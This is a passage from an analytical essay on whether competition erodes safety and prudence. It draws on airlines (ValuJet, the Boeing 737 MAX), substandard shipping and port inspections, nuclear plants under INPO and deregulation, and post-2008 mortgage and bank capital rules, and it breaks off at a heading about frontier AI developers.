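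Savage thinks the country may have been lucky. Struggling airlines may also have benefited from earlier spending on training and maintenance, which keeps crews and planes fairly safe for some time after budgets are cut. In that case, accidents would lag behind carelessness, as defaults lag behind bad lending.

### A stricter minimum for commuter airlines

In the same year that Congress deregulated fares, the FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines, which flew small planes to minor airports. The new rules covered maintenance, pilot qualifications, crew training and equipment. The FAA had been working on them since the early 1970s for unrelated reasons. Oster (2012) gives the number of passengers killed per million boardings:

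| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

The 20 largest airlines already did what the new rules required, and their death rate hardly changed in the first seven years. At the other airlines, it fell by about two-thirds. We would expect this pattern if the rules forced careless airlines to spend what careful ones already spent.

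Commuter airlines were also replacing piston-engined planes with safer turboprops, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. Something other than the rules must have helped the largest airlines after 1985.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline, began flying in 1993 and grew fast. In May 1996, one of its planes caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

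SabreTech, ValuJet's maintenance contractor, had removed expired oxygen generators during another job. These devices supply oxygen to passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. According to BTW Media, workers put them in cardboard boxes, which travelled in the cargo hold with some tyres. At least one generator went off.

In its accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed SabreTech for packing and labelling the generators badly, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds. The aviation reporter Lopez points out that the NTSB had recommended this equipment in 1988. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (1997) added that the agency had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance or its contractors.

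ValuJet looks like a careless firm that grew until it had a disaster, but one airline is weak evidence about newer airlines in general. Savage compared 14 newer jet airlines with established ones over the years 1991 to 1995. The newer airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 for the established ones. However, pilots at the newer airlines broke flight rules less often, and an earlier study of airlines that entered in the first years after deregulation found no worse safety record. The newer airlines also made only about 2% of departures, so even a much worse record would have had little effect on the national figures.

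Passengers could not easily have told careful airlines from careless ones by their accident records. A careful airline with three accidents per million departures and 50,000 departures a year would have a 47% chance of going five years without an accident. A careless airline of the same size with twice the accident rate would still have a 22% chance. In a market with several careless airlines, one or two may have no accidents in those five years.

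ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months after the crash, and in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation but kept its duty to regulate it. In 1998, the FAA ordered airlines to install the fire protection that the NTSB had recommended ten years earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had a long safety record and just one major rival in large passenger jets, Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling plane that burned about 15% less fuel. The next July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but instead decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it could deliver that plane sooner.

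The new engines sat higher and further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and was not described in the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to present the plane as little changed, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the FAA made pilots train in a simulator.

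Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA had approved the design, but Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. Under a system called delegation, the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. The practice is decades old, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to do without it. These employees work for a company that wants them to approve the plane. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not find out.

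Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry and wanted to avoid extra pilot training, but it explains less well why Boeing's engineers relied on one sensor when a second was already on board. Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable failure, though it started from a newer design.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a new kind of critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

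The law kept delegation but made it harder to abuse. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had not replaced four bolts, and the FAA capped Boeing's production. Rules on design approval could not have prevented this manufacturing failure. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority, under which Boeing employees do part of the agency's work, for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume some final inspections, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

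### Shipowners who choose their regulator

Shipowners, unlike American airlines, can move to a more lenient safety regulator. They can register a ship in a country where they don't live, and that country, called the flag state, is responsible for enforcing international safety rules on board. Registries earn fees from ships, so some attract owners by doing few checks. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions, writes in *Flag State Performance* that a number of flag states regularly fail to meet their obligations.

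The OECD's *Competitive Advantages Obtained by Some Shipowners* (1996) estimated how much owners could save by breaking the rules. These are daily running costs in dollars at the end of 1994, based on industry sources and meant only as a guide:

| Standard of operation | 20-year-old bulk carrier | Tanker built in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | 4,500 | 4,850 |
| Common practice | 3,750 | 4,250 |
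| Just enough to meet basic safety standards | 3,250 | 3,750 |
| Just enough to keep the ship working | 2,750 | 3,100 |

An owner who ignored the rules saved $500 or $650 a day, depending on the ship, compared with one who barely met them. That was 13% to 15% of a typical ship's running costs. Compared with a careful owner, the owner who ignored the rules saved $1,750 a day on either ship.

The penalties were too small to make breaking the rules unprofitable. In the OECD's example, inspectors detained a bulk carrier for about 30 hours, which cost the owner roughly $16,000, mostly in lost hire. The owner could recover that by breaking the rules for another 32 days. Inspectors would have had to detain the ship about 11 times a year to cancel out the savings.

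Shipping customers had little reason to object to poor maintenance. The OECD's *The Cost to Users of Substandard Shipping* (2001), a consultants' study, found that they benefited from cheap, badly maintained ships. It cites the European Commission as observing that older, low-quality tankers tended to set the market price, so owners of good ships struggled to charge more for quality. Low freight prices led irresponsible owners to cut maintenance. When prices rose, the same owners kept their ships at sea to earn money instead of catching up on repairs.

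Shipowners also shifted much of the harm from accidents onto crews and coastal towns. In most places, international rules capped what a tanker owner had to pay for an oil spill, and insurance usually covered that amount.

Flag states often left inspections to classification societies, private bodies that owners pay to check their ships. An owner who disliked one society's demands could move to another. The leading societies eventually agreed not to accept a ship until it had completed the repairs and surveys its previous society had ordered. That agreement restrained only owners who stayed with the leading societies. In December 1999, the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker with valid certificates, broke up off the French coast and caused a major oil spill.

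### Port inspections under the Paris Memorandum

In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it. An owner can easily register a ship in another country, but inspectors can still check and detain it when it delivers cargo to a port such as Rotterdam.

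The signatories carried out 17,294 inspections in 1993. They now publish lists that rank flags by how often their ships are detained, and ships under the lowest-ranked flags face more inspections. This gives registries a reason to be stricter, because shipowners who choose a lenient flag lose time in port. Authorities can also ban ships that inspectors repeatedly detain.

Around 2000, about one ship inspection in ten led to a detention. In recent years about one in 25 has, even though inspectors now concentrate on the riskiest ships. Worldwide, shipping companies lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and fewer than 30 in 2023.

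Inspections probably contributed, but these trends do not show how much. The International Chamber of Shipping's *IMO Conventions Effective Implementation* (2014) attributes much of the improvement to international rules on safety management and crew training. The Chamber represents shipowners, who have an interest in praising rules they already follow. Satellite navigation and better weather forecasts would also have reduced losses. Careful owners wanted inspectors to catch competitors who ran substandard ships, and the Chamber, which supports enforcement, complains that tolerating such ships gives their owners an unfair commercial advantage.

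If inspectors choose the worst ships, inspected ships may have more accidents than others even when inspections prevent some. To measure the benefit of inspections, researchers therefore have to estimate how risky each ship would have been without one. Knapp (2020), in *Global risk exposure*, uses a statistical model of incident risk to put a money value on the accidents that inspections prevent.

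Port inspections also cause leakage. Inspectors have no power over ships that don't stop at their ports, so ships that would fail can trade elsewhere. In 1996 the OECD expected a two-tier market, in which responsible owners would serve most routes and the rest would be confined to less demanding ones. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, many with doubtful insurance, have carried Russian oil mainly to countries outside the Western sanctions.

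### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies with other nuclear plants feared that another accident anywhere could end the industry. Later that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each American plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch people work and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then grades the plant and reports the grade to the company's chief executive, but not to the public. It also discusses grades at a meeting of chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run is embarrassed in front of people whose own plants depend on everyone's good behaviour.

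Carelessness can also cost a company money before anything goes wrong. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Because the insurer pays for damaged reactors, it has good reason to want those grades to be honest.

The companies had more reason to cooperate than most competitors do. Nearly all were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. They also shared part of the cost of accidents. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the cover for damage to the public under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 at about $660 million in the 1980s. Some of that money would have come from a charge on every reactor owner after an accident at any plant.

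Peer pressure had limits, though. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning letter to the board of the company that ran it, and the company's top executives soon left. This suggests that INPO's criticism had more force once the regulator had closed the plant, which weighs against a suggestion by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, to reduce the NRC's role in favour of INPO.

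### Reactors sold into competitive markets

From the late 1990s, many American states let power companies compete. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that almost half of the country's 103 reactors were sold to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some politicians worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes at those that regulated utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved. Although the plants that were sold produced more electricity, they had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

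Hausman (2014), writing for the London School of Economics, explains this by the cost of shutdowns. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown would then cost its owner $14.4 million in profit. If $1 million of extra maintenance removes a 10% chance of such a shutdown, it saves $1.44 million on average, which is more than it costs. A regulated utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less to gain. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, makes a similar point about monopolies whose profits depend on how much they have invested rather than how well they run their plants.

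It is less certain that deregulation made nuclear plants safer than that it did no harm. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The estimated benefit became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

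Any improvement may also have come from the change of owner rather than from competition. Davis and Wolfram found that operating performance rose by 10%. But the sales also concentrated the industry, leaving three companies with more than a third of its capacity, and a company with many reactors can learn from each of them. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed that output rose after plants were sold, but higher output alone does not show which explanation is right.

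Meltdowns are too rare for any of these studies to measure their risk, so the studies use small failures as a guide. Hausman warns that the results might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect, as in the franchise-value argument.

A carelessly run nuclear plant also cannot take customers from a careful one the way a careless lender can. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so they usually sell all the power they can produce at a price set by other plants. Cutting maintenance may raise a reactor's profit for a while, but it does not reduce other reactors' sales. Selling the reactors exposed their owners to market prices without making them compete on safety.

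### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that accidents are more visible in some industries. Crashes badly hurt ValuJet and Boeing, and airlines know that passengers notice them. But Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and passengers can't judge it until something goes wrong. Airlines ordered thousands of 737 MAX jets before the first crash. Oil spills are visible too, yet companies kept hiring substandard tankers because the public did not know or care whose oil was on board. Visible accidents shorten the time a careless firm can prosper, but the firm can still win business before one happens.

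Liability caps explain less of the difference in safety records. Nuclear power did not develop a record like that of substandard shipping, though owners' liability was capped in both industries. Congress has extended the nuclear cap seven times, according to AIER (2026). Wolak and Taylor compared nuclear power with finance, another industry that can leave the public with enormous losses, and wrote after the 2008 crisis that the American nuclear industry's recent safety record appeared to be better. A cap still weakens an owner's reason to prevent the worst accidents, but the available records provide little evidence about those.

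Whether firms could escape a minimum safety standard explains these cases better. Airlines competed on fares after 1978, but the same safety rules applied to all large carriers. Commuter airlines had weaker safety records, and far fewer people died on them after their minimum standard was raised. Shipping also had detailed rules, but owners could choose who enforced them until ports began inspecting ships themselves. Boeing could not choose another regulator, but its own employees did much of the regulator's work. The main evidence against this explanation is that airlines stayed safe in the early 1980s despite a severe shortage of inspectors, so firms may keep meeting a standard for some years through habit and past investment. Minimum standards also cost money, and the American Institute for Economic Research argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's caution has made nuclear plants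 needlessly expensive.

The cost of downtime helps explain why nuclear owners took care and shipowners often did not. A month's shutdown could cost a reactor owner millions, while a typical detention cost a shipowner about as much as breaking the rules saved in a month. But such losses encourage care only if managers expect them. Boeing did not expect the grounding of the 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company around $20 billion, far more than a safer version of MCAS would have.

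Downtime can also discourage safety checks that require a shutdown. In 2001, the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to inspect its reactor for cracks by the end of the year. Its owner wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the next spring, and the NRC agreed to a delay of about six weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant stayed closed for two years.

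## Whether lending rules restored prudence or moved the risk

Airlines could not easily escape a minimum safety standard, but lending can move to companies that a rule does not cover. It is also hard to tell whether a lending rule changed anything, because lenders become more careful after a crash anyway.

Suppose 60 lenders are careful and 5% of their loans default, while 40 lenders of the same size are careless and 20% of theirs default, so the average default rate is 11%. A crash then closes 35 of the careless lenders. The average among the rest falls to about 6%, even though no lender has changed its standards and no regulator has written a rule. The surviving lenders are also frightened and investors have stopped buying risky loans, so a law passed a year or two later will seem to have worked.

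After the 2008 financial crisis, subprime lending had almost stopped by the time Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the Act's main mortgage rule took effect only in 2014. Much of the decline in securitisation also came before the new rules, according to the *Evaluation of the Effects of the G20 Financial Regulatory Reforms on Securitisation* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

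Researchers can separate a rule's effect from that of fear after a crash when the rule covers some loans and exempts similar ones, since fear should affect both. They can also compare strict and lenient examiners who take turns at the same bank, or study a rule that changed in calm times. *Mortgage Leverage and House Prices* (Johnson, 2019) takes the last approach. In 1999, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began to apply different limits on borrowers' debt relative to their income. Where local lenders already dealt with Freddie Mac, which had the tighter limit, house prices immediately fell relative to other places, and the boom and bust of the 2000s were smaller. No crash had frightened lenders in 1999, so this is good evidence that a lending limit can restrain a boom.

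However, comparing covered loans with exempt ones can overstate a rule's effect on total lending. If a rule stops covered lenders from making ten loans and exempt lenders make those ten instead, the gap between the two groups changes by 20 loans while total lending stays the same. Seru (2019), who worked on two of the main studies of leakage, argued that analysts need to examine a rule's effects on banks and nonbank lenders together.

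### The reforms of 1933, 1989 and 1991

The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance. It also banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest on savings, partly to stop banks from bidding for deposits and then taking risks to pay for them. About 4,000 American banks closed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

Deposit insurance probably helped reduce bank failures, because savers no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw their money. But the government had closed every bank in March 1933 and reopened only those it considered sound, so many of the weakest were already closed when the insurance began. The effect of the caps on deposit interest rates is even harder to identify, since market rates stayed below them for most of the next two decades.

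Inflation later pushed market rates well above the caps, and savers moved to money market funds, which could pay more because they were not banks. These funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982. Congress began to phase out the caps in 1980, after the outflow of savings had made them hard to sustain.

In 1989 Congress abolished the regulator and the insurer of savings and loan associations. It also created a government company, which closed 747 insolvent associations that regulators had left open. Sound lenders no longer had to match the deposit rates those associations had offered.

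Congress passed a second law in 1991 to stop regulators from waiting so long again. As a bank's capital falls past set thresholds, regulators must restrict its growth and dividends and make it raise money. If its equity drops to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else.

This system is weak because it relies on the capital a bank reports. A bank that reports $8 of capital per $100 of assets but has not reported $7 of losses really has only $1 of capital, yet it triggers no corrective action. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential examination records from 2000 to 2023 to study how supervisors handled such banks. Supervisors' ratings predicted most failures within a year, but supervisors used the 1991 law's formal corrective powers on only about a quarter of the banks that failed. The average failure still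 cost the deposit insurer 23 cents per dollar of the bank's assets. Corrections to banks' accounts after examinations explained up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years, so the automatic thresholds work only if an examiner first makes the bank report its losses.

### A duty to check that borrowers can repay

Since January 2014, American mortgage lenders have had to use reliable records to verify that a borrower can afford the payments, and a borrower can sue a lender that doesn't. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the detailed rule, estimated that damages would average almost $30,000 if the borrower sued within three years and more than $50,000 if the case arose from a foreclosure.

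Lenders wanted to know in advance what would satisfy a court, so the Bureau gave legal protection to a class of "qualified mortgages". The balance on these loans could not grow, and the borrower's total monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of monthly income.

The Bureau temporarily exempted loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy from the 43% limit, so the limit applied mainly to jumbo mortgages, which are too large for the two companies to buy. In *Regulating Household Leverage*, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) compared jumbo loans above and below the limit, before and after the rule. They also used the exempt loans to estimate how the jumbo market would have changed without the rule.

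Interest on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $1,700 to $2,600 over five years for an average loan. But 15% of the affected loans were never made, and lenders and borrowers reduced another 20% to fit under the limit. DeFusco and colleagues calculate that the higher interest would have caused only about a tenth of this drop by deterring borrowers, so lenders must have pulled back. Lending fell most among firms that relied on brokers or other outsiders to collect borrowers' documents. Brokers had little reason to check borrowers, so the rule seems to have reduced the kind of lending it targeted.

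Its effect on defaults looks much smaller. Among jumbo loans made between 2005 and 2008, borrowers just above the 43% limit defaulted little more often than borrowers just below it. As many as 24% of mortgages made in 2007 defaulted within five years, and applying the limit to all of that year's mortgages would have lowered the share by about 0.2 percentage points. *How a rule to protect consumers reduced access to credit*, a summary from Rice Business at Johnson's university, concludes that the rule reduced access to credit without reducing defaults.

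That conclusion is fair for the 43% limit but too harsh for the rule as a whole. The estimate does not measure the benefit of verifying income, and a recorded debt ratio of 40% means little if the borrower invented the income. It also assumes that the limit does not change house prices. Johnson's own study of the 1999 limits suggests that tighter limits hold down prices in a boom, which could prevent defaults even among borrowers whose loans the limit did not constrain.

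The Bureau has since replaced the 43% limit with a test based mainly on a loan's interest rate. Lenders still have to verify that the borrower can repay.

### Keeping 5% of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the risk. Regulators exempted bundles of qualified home mortgages, so the best evidence comes from commercial mortgages, which finance property such as offices, shops and blocks of flats. The rule has applied to these since December 2016, with exemptions for about 60% of the market.

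Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared loans covered by risk retention rules with exempt ones. Covered loans shrank by 3.6 percentage points of the property's value, or $360,000 on a $10 million building. The property's income exceeded loan payments by a wider margin, and fewer covered loans ran into trouble than their visible features would predict. But their interest rates were about 0.47 percentage points higher, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

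Other studies also find that the loans became safer, but not that they became more expensive. *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting* (Sah and Singh, 2025) found lower interest rates after the rule. A safer loan should normally cost less, so the studies may disagree because some adjust for safety more fully than others. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* reports fewer expected defaults, less shopping for favourable credit ratings and slower growth in lending.

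The issuer can keep 5% of every security in the bundle, or the 5% can be the bundle's riskiest part, whose holder takes the first losses. The table shows what each holder would lose on a $100 million bundle, assuming for simplicity that both stakes have a face value of $5 million.

| Loss on the whole bundle | Loss to the holder of the riskiest part | Loss to the holder of 5% of every security |
|---|---|---|
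| $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| $5 million | $5 million | $250,000 |
| $20 million | $5 million | $1 million |

The first-loss holder therefore has much more reason to care about ordinary defaults. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi studied 206 bundles of commercial mortgages in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (2019) and found that investors accepted yields 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower when a first-loss holder was in place. The difference was largest for the riskier securities investors bought.

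Issuers who chose this form always sold the first-loss part to an outside investor, as the rule allows, so the firm that made the loans might keep no stake in them. But the investor must hold that part for five years and can usually have loans it dislikes removed from the bundle. Someone with money at risk therefore checks the loans, much as mortgage insurers once checked home loans.

The rule also removed a way to recognise careful issuers. An issuer confident in its loans could previously show this by keeping more of the risk than its rivals. Under the rule, issuers kept the legal minimum in every case where Flynn and colleagues could find the share retained. A minimum standard can make the average loan safer while making it harder for an unusually careful firm to stand out.

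In February 2018, a federal appeals court freed many managers of collateralised loan obligations from the rule that they keep a 5% stake. These obligations are bundles of loans to companies that are usually already heavily in debt, and about $500 billion of them existed at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (2018). The Financial Stability Board found mixed evidence on how the ruling affected prices, and little sign that keeping a stake made managers choose safer loans in normal times. Some managers had financed their stake with outside investors' money, which partly defeated the rule's purpose.

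### Capital and stress tests

After 2008, regulators required banks to hold more capital and began using stress tests, which estimate what a large bank would lose in a severe recession, to check whether it had enough. Suppose a bank must have at least $4.50 of capital left for every $100 of assets, and the recession would cost it $5. A bank that starts with $11 would have $6 left and pass, but one that starts with $9 would have only $4 left and would have to raise money, pay out less to shareholders or shrink.

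A bank can shrink by selling loans. If the second bank, with 9 of capital and 100 of assets, sells 18 of loans at full value and uses the money to repay debt, it has 82 of assets left and its capital ratio rises from 9% to 11%. The sale makes the bank safer by transferring the loans to another owner.

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracked who owned large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several banks usually share such a loan, so the study could compare banks with more and less capital that had lent to the same company. Banks short of capital sold more of their loan shares, especially in loans that required more capital. When the lending banks' capital was one standard deviation lower, nonbanks held 3.25 percentage points more of the loan, compared with an average of about 23%. Banks also sold more when unexpected details in the American version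 of the new international capital rules left them short of capital, so the pattern does not simply reflect badly run banks making bad loans.

In the 2008 crisis, loans with a larger share of nonbank funding fell further in price, and borrowers had more trouble renewing them. The problem was worst where the nonbanks depended on funding that could disappear quickly. Unlike banks, nonbanks had no insured deposits and might not be able to borrow from the central bank.

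Stress tests had a similar effect on home loans. After the 2011 test, the tested banks approved a smaller share of jumbo mortgage applications, and banks with less capital cut back more.

The Financial Stability Board's earlier reviews found that the capital reforms had made banks more resilient. But stress tests help protect banks only against the scenarios regulators test. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had assumed that rates would fall. A 2018 law had also spared banks of its size from some of the strictest requirements.

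### Different supervisors, same rules

Supervisors can enforce a strict lending rule leniently. American banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the 1990s the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on how the bank is doing, so differences between the grades the two supervisors give mostly reflect differences between the supervisors.

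*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal examiners, and more banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, so it is not direct evidence about larger banks such as Washington Mutual.

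State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. Many also lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. But banks did consider leniency when they chose which states to enter or move to. A bank can therefore choose a lenient state regulator, much as a shipowner chooses a lenient flag, though it cannot escape its federal examiner so easily.

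Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Some banks happened to get a stricter supervisor early on, and stretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already identified as troubled. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%. Supervisors closed these banks about a year sooner, and the deposit insurer's losses were lower by about 9% of the banks' assets. The extra failures were partly a success, because lenient supervisors had let similar banks stay open and take more risks at the insurer's expense. But the strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, including to businesses that were relatively likely to repay.

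After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, and in 2011 the banks it had supervised moved to stricter federal supervisors. Congress had created the agency in 1989 to replace the failed savings and loan regulator, and it was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of those fees, and Countrywide switched to the agency's supervision in 2007.

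Granja and Leuz (2018), in *Strict Supervision, Bank Lending and Business Activity*, compared these banks with others lending in the same county in the same year. The new supervisors made them admit more losses and manage risk better. Their lending to small businesses then rose by about 10%. In the counties where these banks mattered most, more businesses opened and more existing ones closed, perhaps because banks stopped renewing bad loans to keep them alive.

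The increase in lending came from banks with above-average capital, while weaker banks lent less. This helps reconcile the two studies, because a bank with capital to spare can admit its losses and still lend, but a bank near the required minimum has to cut back. In a crisis, more banks are near that minimum.

### Where the lending went

The clearest case of risk moving elsewhere began in March 2013, when American regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. They told banks to be wary of lending that left a company owing more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Banks changed little until regulators made clear in late 2014 that they were serious.

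*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) reports that large, closely supervised banks then cut back and nonbanks took over some of the business. The paper did not find that the nonbanks' lending standards were laxer. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

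How much of the risk returns to banks depends on how much of the nonbanks' funding comes from their own investors. Suppose a fund makes 100 of leveraged loans with 40 from its investors and 60 from a bank. If the loans lose 30, the investors bear all of it. If they lose 50, the bank loses 10, compared with 50 if it had made the loans itself. But if the investors had put in only 10 and the bank 90, the bank would lose 40 of that 50.

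Leakage was larger in home lending. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017) that the share of American mortgages made by nonbanks rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Their share reached 75% among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that mostly serves people with weaker credit.

Banks retreated most from counties where they were more exposed to four new pressures: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the move to stricter supervisors after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Nonbanks filled part of the gap. Buchak and colleagues estimate that regulation explains about 60% of nonbanks' growth and online technology about 30%. The 60% is less certain than the county comparisons because it comes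 from a model that infers regulation's effect from interest rates and market shares. If banks retreated partly because the crash had made them more cautious, the 60% could include that effect.

The growth of nonbank lenders did not bring back the lending of 2005. Every mortgage lender has a duty to verify income, so a borrower cannot avoid it by going to a nonbank. Nonbanks escaped the burden of capital requirements and bank supervision, which apply only to banks.

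Nonbanks also sell almost all their mortgages, mostly with a guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government agency, so much of the risk that left banks ended up with the government. The lenders have little to lose on each loan, so whether this is prudent depends on how strictly the guarantors choose which loans to guarantee.

Stricter supervision can also move risky lending from one bank to another. According to *Supranational supervision*, a European authority took over supervision of the largest banks from national authorities and treated them more strictly, which shifted particularly risky lending to smaller banks. Companies that depended on the strictly supervised banks then had lower sales and fewer employees.

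### Borrowers refused and small banks lost

The 43% limit led lenders to refuse mortgages to only a modest number of people, mainly because regulators had exempted most mortgages outside the jumbo market. In 2014 the limit prevented about $600 million in loans, or 2% of the jumbo market.

The paperwork may have hurt poorer borrowers more. If complying with the rules costs $1,500 a loan, that is 1.5% of a $100,000 mortgage but only 0.3% of a $500,000 one. DeFusco and colleagues cite research by D'Acunto and Rossi, who found that lenders made fewer small mortgages after the Dodd-Frank Act passed and suggested such fixed costs as a reason.

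Fixed costs also weigh more on small banks, and new rules may have sped up their decline. But the decline began long before the Act, which critics often blame for it. The number of commercial banks in the country fell from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,350 by the early 2010s, before most of the Act's rules took effect. Mergers across state lines, better technology and two waves of failures had already removed thousands. The number of banks alone is not enough to work out how much the rules added to the decline.

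The Financial Stability Board found no strong evidence that the securitisation reforms materially harmed lending overall. It warned that many rules had changed at once and that the market had not yet been through a full boom-and-bust cycle.

### Looser rules and private credit

American regulators have begun to loosen some of these rules. In November 2025, they approved lower minimums for the capital that the largest banks must hold against their total assets, so that banks could hold more government bonds. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models behind its stress tests. Banks had complained that the results were unpredictable, but a bank that knows the model can take on more of the risks that the model underestimates.

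In December 2025, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the leveraged lending guidance, saying it was too restrictive and had pushed business to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues' findings support the second reason. But if a rule moves lending outside the banks, regulators could extend the rule to nonbanks instead of lifting it. Lifting it lets banks compete again for loans to the most indebted companies, and nonbanks may offer easier terms to keep the business.

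Concern about nonbanks now centres mostly on private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. These funds often lock in their investors' money for years, which makes them less vulnerable to sudden withdrawals than the nonbanks that struggled in 2008. But outsiders know little about the loans or how much the funds have borrowed from banks. The Financial Stability Board has asked authorities to watch the growing use of private credit in securitisation, and says it is unclear whether the nonbanks that took over risks from banks can withstand heavy losses.

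In September 2025, the American car-parts maker First Brands and the subprime car lender Tricolor went bankrupt, and several banks lost money. The next month Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that some of the ways lenders were repackaging loans reminded him of the years before 2008. In December, the Bank began an exercise asking banks and private funds how each would respond to the same severe downturn, which should help show whether the funds' losses would come back to the banks.

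## Whether frontier AI developers face the same pressure

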